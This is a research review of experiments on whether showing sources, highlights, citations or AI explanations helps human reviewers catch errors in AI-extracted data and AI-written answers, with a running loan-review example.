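#### How the believed error rate can fall

A reviewer's estimate of how often the AI is wrong (*q*) may fall as she works. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that users learn how reliable an AI really is only when they verify its answers, and that unchecked use gives them a noisier and overly favourable impression. A reviewer who reads fewer pages would then find fewer errors, conclude that errors are rare and read even less. In another theoretical model, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who overestimate the AI's chance of success may rely on it too much. Neither result comes from observing people check documents.

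*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models both whether a person checks and for how long. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the true rate is above 8.5%, someone who believes it is a tenth of that saves about 12 minutes per task up front but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because she misses ten times as many errors.

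Lijo's model also predicts that showing sources reduces missed errors, which the worked case above contradicts for the careful reviewer. The model assumes that easier verification shortens the search for any error. In the worked case, the highlight speeds up the search only for errors visible in the box, and the amendment on page 5 takes as long to find as before.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The prompt also stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the result is weak evidence about people, who have to estimate those costs themselves.

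### Experts on realistic tasks

If how carefully people check depends on how much a missed error matters, they should check more carefully in their own jobs than in an online experiment. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found a pattern consistent with this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Of seven studies with domain experts on realistic tasks, four found no automation bias and three found much weaker evidence of it than other studies did. Another seven studies that did find the bias used crowd workers, or experts on tasks that didn't match their work. The counts are slightly uncertain because the survey gives a total of nine studies with automation bias, but its groups add up to ten.

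Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants, such as crowd workers trying to finish as many tasks as they can, had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That amounts to a low *L*. But experts may also read a familiar document faster, which lowers *c*, and know which mistakes to look for, which raises *d*. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which participants can't check against a page. The survey therefore can't show that higher stakes explain the difference.

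Expertise doesn't always prevent over-trust, either. *VArify* cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (facts stored as networks of linked items) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. Ziadeh and Knoche report that in tasks with text or images, mental fatigue can lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted. Loan review is such a task, and although the reviewer is an expert doing her real job, she may be on her two-hundredth payslip of the day. If another department finds a missed error months later, her *L* may not be much higher than a crowd worker's.

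## Do reviewers check extracted data faster and as accurately when shown its source?

If source links work as vendors describe, reviewers who have them should finish sooner and miss no more errors than reviewers who don't. Researchers can test this by giving some reviewers the source beside each value and others only the document, then timing both groups and comparing their decisions with known answers. The most similar experiments used science news, medical papers and court files instead of payslips. They also differed in what they showed beside each value, from a few paragraphs of text to an AI system's verdict.

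### Passages instead of the whole article

CSIRO, the research agency whose SCILIRE tool shows three matching paragraphs for a table cell, also tested this kind of display in a controlled experiment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 crowd workers in the United States to judge facts extracted from three news articles, each about conserving a threatened animal. Five fields were extracted from each article: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect and rated how sure they were. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong.

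A button beside each answer opened supporting information, which differed between three groups of 54 people. One group got the whole article as a searchable PDF. Another got three paragraphs that the software had picked by searching for words from the field and the answer. The last group got an explanation written by a language model. The model was prompted to justify every answer, right or wrong, but for some wrong answers it explained the mistake instead. Participants in this group read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct.

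| Measure | Full PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer, correct judgments only | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate, calculated | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False rejection rate, calculated | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Confidence in own judgments (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

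Passages cut the time per answer by 28% and AI explanations by 45%. Both reductions are statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy are not (p = 0.08). Irons and colleagues conclude that passages are a reasonable compromise between speed and accuracy. However, they chose group sizes to detect a medium-sized effect, so passages could still lower accuracy by a few points without the experiment detecting it.

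Irons and colleagues show the catch rates only in a plot, but the average accuracy and acceptance figures are enough to calculate them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that participants judged correctly, by accepting right ones or rejecting wrong ones. Acceptance is the percentage they accepted, whether right or wrong. Accuracy minus acceptance therefore equals the percentage that were wrong and rejected minus the percentage that were wrong and accepted. For the PDF group, this is 85.7 − 71.5 = 14.2 points. Since those two percentages add up to 30, the wrong answers participants rejected made up 22.1% of all answers, or 74% of the wrong ones.

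The overall accuracy of the three groups differs by only five points, but they made very different mistakes. People with an AI explanation accepted nearly everything, including more than half of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the others. They don't claim that passages worked better than the PDF, so the gap between 74% and 81% may be chance. All three groups were about equally sure of their judgments, so the people who missed the most errors didn't realize it.

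Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information often helped people, but automating the decision made them worse at noticing errors. Retrieving passages automated only the search, while the AI explanation also recommended an answer.

#### What the rates would mean for a lender

Most reviewers of extracted data would meet far fewer errors than these participants did. Suppose that ten of 200 extracted values are wrong and that the rates from the experiment stay the same:

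| Display | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct values rejected, of 190 | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 7 | 17 | 90% |
| Three passages | 8 | 30 | 84% |
| AI explanation | 4 | 4 | 95% |

The AI explanation now has the best overall accuracy, although it has the worst catch rate and does no better than accepting all 200 values unread.

False rejections also reduce the time saved. Checking 200 values against passages instead of the PDF would save about 43 minutes but add about 13 false rejections. If each takes more than about three and a half minutes to resolve, no time is saved overall.

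The experiment's design probably caused some of those false rejections. Participants with passages couldn't open the article, so they had to guess when the three paragraphs didn't settle a question. Irons and colleagues speculate that people in this position preferred to reject. A reviewer who has the whole document could read on instead, which would take longer but should prevent some false rejections. The experiment is therefore closer to a screen that shows only a supporting passage than to one that draws a box on the full page.

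#### Short answers, lists and summaries

The passages did less well on longer answers. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated the short answers (location and technology) from the lists and summaries (threats, main finding and recommended actions). On short answers, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. On lists and summaries, the PDF group was significantly more accurate than the group with AI explanations. It was also more accurate than the passage group, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

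Participants also accepted fewer lists and summaries when shown passages than when shown the PDF, and more when shown AI explanations than when shown either. Irons and colleagues think people may have accepted the AI's answers because long ones were hard work to check.

In the invented loan file, gross pay is a short answer, and one line of the payslip may be enough to confirm it. The loan repayments are a list, so the reviewer has to look through the whole bank statement, not just three retrieved paragraphs, to confirm that none are missing.

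#### Invented errors and attentive participants

The language model had answered all 15 fields correctly, so Irons and colleagues had to create the wrong answers. They asked the model for plausible but incorrect ones and edited them to match the style of the correct answers. For a study of a bird in Scotland, the wrong location was "Alberta, Canada", and thermal-imaging drones replaced the camera traps used in the study.

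Reviewers shown a passage can probably catch errors of this kind more easily than wrong-instance errors, which are copied from elsewhere in the document. An article about Scottish birds presumably doesn't mention Alberta, so a search for it returns paragraphs that don't support the answer. A search for a wrong-instance error does find a matching passage, so the 81% catch rate is weak evidence of how often reviewers would notice one.

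The experiment also left out people who hardly looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues discarded an article from a participant's results if the participant finished it in under 30 seconds, never opened the PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants who lost two or more articles this way. These exclusions make the comparison between kinds of evidence cleaner, but they remove the behaviour that worries critics of source links, which is accepting a value because a source exists, so the catch rates apply to people who opened the evidence.

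### Links that people placed by hand

Reviewers in a randomised trial of Data Abstraction Assistant had both a source link and the whole document. The program shows a medical paper beside a form, for people copying data into a systematic review, a study that combines the results of many others. The first person fills in the form and marks the place in the paper that supports each answer, and can copy text across. A second person checks the form and can click on a flag to jump to the marked place. *Data Abstraction Assistant (DAA)*, an abstract from the early months of the trial, describes this process.

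Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, set out the design. Each pair of participants would work on six papers, two under each of three procedures:

- With source links, the less experienced person filled in the form and marked the sources, and the more experienced one checked it.
- With ordinary verification, they divided the work in the same way but had no links.
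- With independent extraction, both people filled in the whole form and then settled their differences.

The study in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025) had 52 participants, grouped into 26 pairs. All had abstracted data before, and one member of each pair had published at least three systematic reviews, so they represent professional reviewers better than crowd workers do. The forms had a median of 121 items per paper, and two experienced investigators prepared the answer key. Omissions and wrong entries both counted as errors.

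In the final results, 17% of items were wrong with source links, 16% with ordinary verification and 15% with independent extraction. Links therefore came with about one more error per 121-item form than ordinary verification. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 1.08 times as high with links as with ordinary verification (95% interval 0.99 to 1.17). Because the interval includes 1, the trial doesn't establish that links cause errors, but it suggests that they prevented very few, if any. The odds with links were 1.12 times as high as with independent extraction (1.03 to 1.22).

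Saldanha and colleagues had expected links to reduce errors. They planned for a 12% error rate with ordinary verification, assuming that less experienced people would get 24% of items wrong, as in a pilot study, and that the second person would correct half of these. If less experienced people also got 24% wrong in the trial, the second person removed only about a third of the errors with ordinary verification and slightly fewer with links. This rough estimate suggests that people miss a larger share of the errors that arise in real work than of the invented ones in the CSIRO experiment.

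The trial doesn't show why links failed to help. Marking a source may have made the first person more careful, and jumping straight to it may have made the second person less careful, so that the effects cancelled out. Many items also required judgment, such as whether a study had hidden the treatment assignment properly, which finding the right sentence doesn't settle. Omissions presumably had no mark, because the first person had found nothing to mark. The comparison covers only the finished forms, so it can't separate the first person's mistakes from the second person's failures to notice them.

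#### Twenty extra minutes

Working with source links took 20 minutes longer per paper than ordinary verification (95% interval 1 to 40) and 46 minutes less than independent extraction (26 to 66). These times cover both people's work, including the first person's marking of sources by hand. Extraction software makes its links automatically, so the extra 20 minutes shouldn't be treated as evidence that it slows the work. The trial doesn't show how long the second person's check took with and without links, which is the comparison that matters for a verification screen.

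The extra time is also uncertain. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues gave earlier figures for the same trial, with both kinds of verification taking about 90 minutes per paper. Participants recorded those times themselves. Automatic logs, which the trial was meant to use where possible, keep counting when somebody leaves the computer, and this may explain some of the difference.

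In both sets of figures, the tool saved time only when compared with two people extracting everything separately. Ordinary verification without links saved at least as much time.

The error figures apply to extraction software better than the times do. People who had just read the passage placed the links, so the links were probably more accurate than the boxes software finds by post-hoc matching. If these links didn't reduce errors, less accurate ones seem unlikely to do so in similar work. Results could still differ for payslips and bank statements, because more of their fields hold a number that a reviewer can confirm at a glance.

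### An AI verdict with the page highlighted

Court files in debt cases resemble loan files more than medical papers do. Reviewers compare dates, addresses and balances across statements and sworn declarations, some of them scanned. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt collection cases. In a default judgment, the creditor wins because the borrower hasn't responded, so nobody on the other side has checked the papers.

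Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant for this work with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, which averaged about 55 pages, and decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, including that sworn evidence supports the balance the creditor claims and that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment.

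All the students had the files and a checklist of the requirements, and some also had the assistant. For each question, the assistant showed a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation and supporting quotations. A link opened the original page, usually with the quotation highlighted.

The assistant used a language model, GPT-4.1, to pick out relevant quotations and tables. The software then searched the file for each one and discarded any it couldn't find, and the model wrote its verdict and explanation from the rest. The model therefore had the highlighted text as input when it reached its verdict, which isn't true when software adds a box by searching for a value that has already been extracted.

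With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94% of requirements. The time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, which implies a drop from about 49 to 37 seconds. The largest gains came on requirements that send the reviewer through many pages for a specific fact:

| Requirement | Accuracy, files alone | Accuracy, with assistant | Time saved | Assistant's verdict alone |
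|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 34% | 87% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% | 94% |
| Borrower's address | 85% | 92% | 31% | 89% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% (not significant) | 92% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% | 93% |

The last two gains in accuracy aren't statistically significant. Every case also met two other requirements, a signed declaration and proof that the borrower agreed to the debt. Students judged each requirement correctly at least 95% of the time, even without help.

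Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students without the assistant found 67 of 89 unmet requirements (75%) and those with it found 75 (84%). Over the same cases, students without it wrongly marked about 144 satisfied requirements as unmet, compared with about 76 for those with it. The unmet requirements are defects in the creditor's papers, not mistakes by the AI, so the 84% isn't a catch rate for wrong extracted values. A time limit may also have affected the comparison. After ten minutes the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which would make slower students miss more defects.

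#### Was it the source or the verdict?

Every student who had the assistant saw both the source display and the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The verdict alone could have produced most of the gain in accuracy. The assistant by itself was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Based on an average of the published figures, a student who copied every verdict without opening a page would have been right about 93% of the time, which would account for roughly four of the five points gained. Copying verdicts could also explain the speed, since it takes very little time.

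The students seem to have done more than copy the assistant's verdicts. With its help, they were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although Worledge and colleagues haven't shown this difference to be statistically significant. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but on several requirements they followed a few wrong verdicts in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The highlighted quotations may have helped them find the mistakes, but a fair test needs another group that sees the verdict without its source, or the source without a verdict.

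The CSIRO experiment suggests that the distinction matters. People who read an AI's argument for an answer caught about half as many wrong answers as people who read passages. That AI argued for wrong answers as well as right ones, whereas the court assistant evaluated the evidence and was usually correct. When an AI is more accurate than the reviewer, its verdict can raise overall accuracy and still make the AI's mistakes harder for the reviewer to notice.

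Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment that comes closer to testing highlights on their own. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students a task based on legal complaints, with help from AI highlights or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The students were doing a legal task rather than checking extracted values, so the result supports the claim that highlights save time but provides little evidence about the catch rate.

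### How the baseline changes the time saved

ExaCT, an older tool, shows how much a time saving depends on what it is compared with. The National Research Council of Canada and the University of California, San Francisco, developed it to extract 21 facts from reports of medical trials, including the sample size, dose and funding source. For most facts, it offers five candidate sentences in order of confidence and highlights the words that seem to contain the answer. The reviewer can confirm, reject or change these suggestions.

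Gates, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, timed three experienced reviewers on 75 reports. The reviewers needed 21.6 hours to extract the facts by hand and 17.9 hours to review and correct ExaCT's output, a saving of 17%. No reviewer used ExaCT on a report they had already read for the study, so familiarity doesn't explain the saving.

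A second person spent 10.7 hours checking the data extracted by hand, which brought the manual total to 32.3 hours. Replacing both people with one person using ExaCT would save 45% of that time. Gates and colleagues advise against this because most of ExaCT's answers needed at least some editing. The same measurements give a saving of 17% or 45%, depending on whether the second check stays. A vendor's figure, such as the 40–60% cut in manual review at an unnamed bank, is hard to interpret without knowing which steps the old process included.

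Gates and colleagues attribute the time saved to reviewers finding the relevant text sooner. The rest of the work was often like manual extraction, because reviewers had to add missing facts and correct wrong ones. For a typical field, the tool's answer was fully correct in only 48% of reports.

The quality of the extracted values may affect review speed more than the highlights do. Reviewing ExaCT's output took a median of 13.8 minutes per report, while checking a form filled in by a colleague, without highlights, took 8.0 minutes. The second task was also easier in other ways, but reviewers have less to do when most values are correct and only need confirming.

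Gates and colleagues didn't compare the accuracy of the two methods, so part of the time saved could come from less careful reading. ExaCT also dates from 2010, before current language models, so its 48% doesn't show how well newer software extracts data.

Time is harder to measure in ordinary work than in a timed experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) had the language model Claude extract data for systematic reviews and a person verify the result. They report that it was difficult to consistently track how long people spent, and that classifying errors required subjective judgment. Organisations that report savings from their own operations face the same problems, and usually have no answer key or comparison group.

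### The experiments side by side

The errors in this table aren't comparable between rows because each experiment counted different things. "Wrong judgments" in the CSIRO experiment include false rejections, while the figures for Data Abstraction Assistant are counts of errors left in the finished forms.

| Experiment | Task | Reviewers | Comparison | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Judge 15 facts extracted from science news | 162 crowd workers | Full PDF, three passages or AI explanation | 45.8, 33.0 and 25.4 s per answer | Wrong judgments: 14.3%, 16.9% and 19.2%. Wrong answers accepted: about 26%, 19% and 59% |
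| Data Abstraction Assistant trial | Extract and check about 121 items per medical paper | 52 people with experience, in 26 pairs | Links placed by hand, ordinary verification or independent extraction | With links, 20 min longer than ordinary verification and 46 min shorter than independent extraction | Items wrong at the end: 17%, 16% and 15% |
| Worledge and colleagues | Decide whether debt cases meet seven legal requirements | 66 law students | Files alone, or files plus AI verdict, explanation, quotations and highlighted page | About 49 and 37 s per requirement | Wrong decisions: about 12% and 6% |
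| Gates and colleagues | Extract 21 facts per medical trial report | 3 experienced reviewers | By hand, or with highlighted candidate sentences | 21.6 and 17.9 h for 75 reports | Not measured |

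## What happens when a citation or highlight accompanies a wrong answer?

Experiments on AI-written answers have had mixed results on whether showing evidence beside an answer helps people reject wrong ones. In one experiment, people accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlights. In another, they accepted fewer when they had links to sources.

Researchers knew that highlights could mislead people before language models became widespread. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) studied highlights in classification work. According to *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), that study found that good highlights reduced the time and effort needed to make a decision, while poor ones made people less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues then tested highlights in language model answers, which people had to judge as right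 or wrong.

### Highlights chosen by the model that answered

In a method called highlighted chain of thought, the language model first copies out the question and tags the facts it identifies as important. It then writes its reasoning and answer, with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so the reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

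Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge ten answers each as right or wrong. The answers came from a pool of 60 right and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic word problems and questions about a passage of text. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Students had two minutes per answer and weren't allowed scratch paper.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
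|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly (catch rate) | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Students with highlights decided about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. They were more willing to accept answers in general, and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the gap for students without highlights was 51 points.

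Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test. Individual students differed widely, but if the groups were about the same size, the fall in the catch rate is about 2.6 standard errors, based on the published spread, and is probably more than chance. The gain on right answers is about 0.9 standard errors and could easily be chance.

The time limit also complicates the comparison. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues counted the answer as rejected, so the student was marked correct if the answer was wrong and incorrect if it was right. Students without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often, so this rule may have exaggerated both differences.

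Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise the overall share of correct judgments by about 3.3 percentage points on common benchmarks, because the models answer most of those questions correctly. This share can rise even while people miss more errors, as it did with AI explanations in the lender example based on the CSIRO experiment.

#### Three wrong answers that students accepted

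The same model wrote the answer and chose the highlights, so a fact it overlooked could be missing from both. In one example, a passage about American football describes three fourth-quarter field goals by the same kicker, of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model did not highlight the third and answered that he had kicked two. The passage was on the screen, so a student who read all of it could have counted the third.

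The missing second repayment in the invented loan file is a similar case. The highlight on the first repayment is accurate, but the reviewer has to look elsewhere to find that the list is incomplete.

Highlights can also mark all the right facts when the calculation is wrong. In a second example, a festival costs 420, the organiser has 90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model correctly calculated the club's share as 84 but did not subtract it, so it gave the shortfall as 330 instead of 246. In a third, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Tracing the numbers back to the question would not reveal either error, because the model copied them correctly. A reviewer would face the same problem with the miscalculated monthly income in the loan file.

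### Links to pages that could contradict the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with links to web pages. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Each participant saw every combination, and nobody learned during the experiment which answers were right.

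| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong | Time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 53 s |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 63 s |
| Links only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 83 s |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 86 s |

Explanations led participants to agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and that difference is statistically significant (p = 0.002). But adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit when Theta was wrong.

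The scores on wrong answers are all worse than guessing because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions, each of which fewer than half of the participants in a pilot test had answered correctly. People already tended to believe the wrong answer, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the 54.83% and 72.21% in the highlighting experiment.

The links also came from a different system, the AI search engine Perplexity, while ChatGPT wrote the explanations. For each wrong answer, Kim and colleagues asked both systems why it was correct. Perplexity still returned real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding that Theta was wrong.

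#### Who opened the links?

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened no links in about three quarters of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those without links.

Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful. They still repeated 63% of the wrong answers, so opening a link didn't reliably prevent mistakes. Participants who had links but didn't open them did somewhat better than those who had no links, and reading the sources can't explain that difference.

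Explaining their reasons afterwards, 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources, and 29 wrote that they had disagreed when it gave no sources. Some found answers more credible just because they came with sources. Showing sources thus encouraged some people to check the answer and reassured others who didn't check, as the two accounts of evidence predict.

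An error was also easier to notice when the explanation contradicted itself: participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time in those cases, compared with 16.7% when a wrong answer's explanation was consistent. For example, the explanation about Brazil began with "yes", then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

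### Physicians who thought a citation supported the AI

Most people in the experiment with links never looked at the evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made their participants look at the evidence. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions with the help of CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, picks an answer with a language model, and cites the passages it used.

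For every question, the physicians went through three steps:

1. They chose an answer on their own.
2. They saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, and had to rate each passage as supporting that answer or not. The instructions told them to rate support separately from whether they thought CORA was right.
3. They kept or changed their own answer.

The passages also had highlights, chosen by the same language model that gave CORA's answer. Its instructions for this step didn't include that answer. They were to mark sentences relevant to the question or to any of the options, so that the highlights wouldn't favour one option.

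The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6% afterwards. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The table shows what happened when a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
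| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support.

There was some reason to rely on perceived support. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues counted a citation as supportive if at least two of them agreed. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions with a supportive citation and on 65.8% of those without one. These percentages imply that CORA got 24 questions wrong and that 11 of those, almost half, had a citation counted as supportive.

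#### Did the source replace scrutiny?

Chanda and colleagues conclude that a displayed source, though meant to enable scrutiny, "can instead substitute for it". Their results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. The physicians had to rate every citation before continuing, so they had less opportunity to ignore the passages than a reviewer who can press Accept. Some may have clicked through the ratings without reading, but others may have read a passage carefully and found it convincing.

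Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. A box around the year-to-date pay could be convincing in the same way, because it marks a real amount of gross pay on the applicant's own payslip.

The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, so the rise in accuracy could have come from the answer alone or from a second chance to think. The physicians rated for themselves how well the citations supported the answer, and the experiment didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who was unsure of her first answer may have been more willing both to see support for CORA's answer and to switch to it, in which case the citation didn't cause the switch.

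The physician was right and CORA was wrong in only 48 cases. The 95% interval for the rate at which physicians kept the right answer is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals are far apart, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Random citations and trust

If people take evidence as proof without reading it, irrelevant citations should raise trust about as much as relevant ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 online participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long.

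Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations appeared as numbers in square brackets, and pointing at a number showed a web address. The software found valid citations by searching Google for pages that matched the text of the answer, much as in post-hoc matching. Some participants instead got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant.

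Ding and colleagues state that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their analysis supports this only weakly. They estimate that having citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and that making them random lowered it by 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. They report no direct test of whether answers with random citations, taken together, differed from answers with none. The clearer result is that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some of them reacted to which citations they were shown.

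However, few people seem to have looked at the citations. Participants pointed at a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. Ding and colleagues call this checking, but pointing showed only the cited page's address, and they didn't record whether anybody read the page. The address could still reveal that a citation was irrelevant if it indicated an unrelated subject.

When participants checked a random citation, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing the irrelevant address may have cancelled the citation's effect, but people may also have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation for why trust was lower in checked answers generally. They expected people to trust later answers less after checking a random citation, but found no significant change.

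Nobody assessed whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether citations led people to believe false ones.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in four ways that could matter: who chose the evidence, whether the evidence could contradict a wrong answer, whether people looked at it, and whether the researchers measured trust or decisions.

| Experiment | Who chose the evidence | Could it contradict a wrong answer? | Did people open it? | Outcome |
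|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | The model that wrote the answer | Yes, but the contradicting fact could be outside the highlights | It was already on the screen | Decisions |
| Kim and colleagues | A separate search engine | Yes, the linked pages were mostly accurate | In 26% of cases | Decisions, confidence and ratings |
| Chanda and colleagues | The model that gave the answer, from passages found by a search | Sometimes, but 11 of 24 wrong answers had a citation judged supportive | They had to rate every passage | Decisions |
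| Ding and colleagues | A web search for the answer's text, or chance | Unknown, because nobody assessed the answers | They pointed at a citation in 10% of cases, which showed only its address | Trust |

It seems most likely that the findings conflict because the evidence contradicted the wrong answer in some cases and not in others. The links helped when they led to pages that showed Theta was wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves also gave people a reason to disagree, and the physicians nearly always kept a right answer when they saw no support for CORA's wrong one. In the highlighting experiment, the highlights could show accurate facts while the answer left out another fact or a step in the calculation. The CSIRO experiment fits this pattern, since people caught more wrong answers with retrieved passages than with an AI that usually argued for the answer.

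This explanation is difficult to separate from the question of who chose the evidence. A model that overlooks a fact while answering may overlook it again while highlighting, whereas an independent search may find it. But even an independent search may return a page that repeats the error if it searches for the text of the wrong answer. An experiment could separate the two by giving people the same wrong answers with different evidence, varying both who chose the evidence and whether it contradicted the answer. None of these four did that. Chanda and colleagues propose part of such an experiment, with evidence that supports the answer, contradicts it or merely matches its topic, and with a group that sees no citations.

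Looking at the evidence probably helps, but it can't explain the conflict by itself. The students had the highlights in front of them and the physicians had to rate every passage, yet both groups accepted many wrong answers. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to open a source or leave it closed. Kim and colleagues observed that people clicked more often in an earlier study where they talked through their decisions with a researcher present (64%) than in the online experiment (26%). Reviewers may likewise open more sources when they know someone is watching than in ordinary work.

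Trust can also rise while agreement with wrong answers falls. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Their rating of how well Theta justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90. Yet the share who agreed with the wrong answer fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. A rise in trust like the one Ding and colleagues measured therefore doesn't show that people would accept more errors.

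The highlighting experiment included reasoning with every answer, but that probably didn't reverse the result. When Kim and colleagues added links to answers that already had explanations, participants still did somewhat better when the answer was wrong, with 23.1% correct instead of 17.2%. Other differences remain untested, including the two-minute limit, the difficulty of the questions and the form of the evidence. A highlight is visible immediately and speeds up reading, while a link takes time to open and may encourage people to slow down. Participants with links took longer, but that could also be because some found contradictions and had to resolve them.

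### Answering a question and checking a field

A reviewer of extracted data usually only has to determine what the document contains. The physicians also needed medical knowledge to decide whether a passage settled a question, and most of Theta's users didn't know the answer beforehand. A reviewer can compare 4,832.00 in a field with 4,832.00 in a highlighted box without specialist knowledge or knowing the answer in advance. A misread digit is also easier to see than most of the errors in these experiments, because the contradiction is inside the highlighted region.

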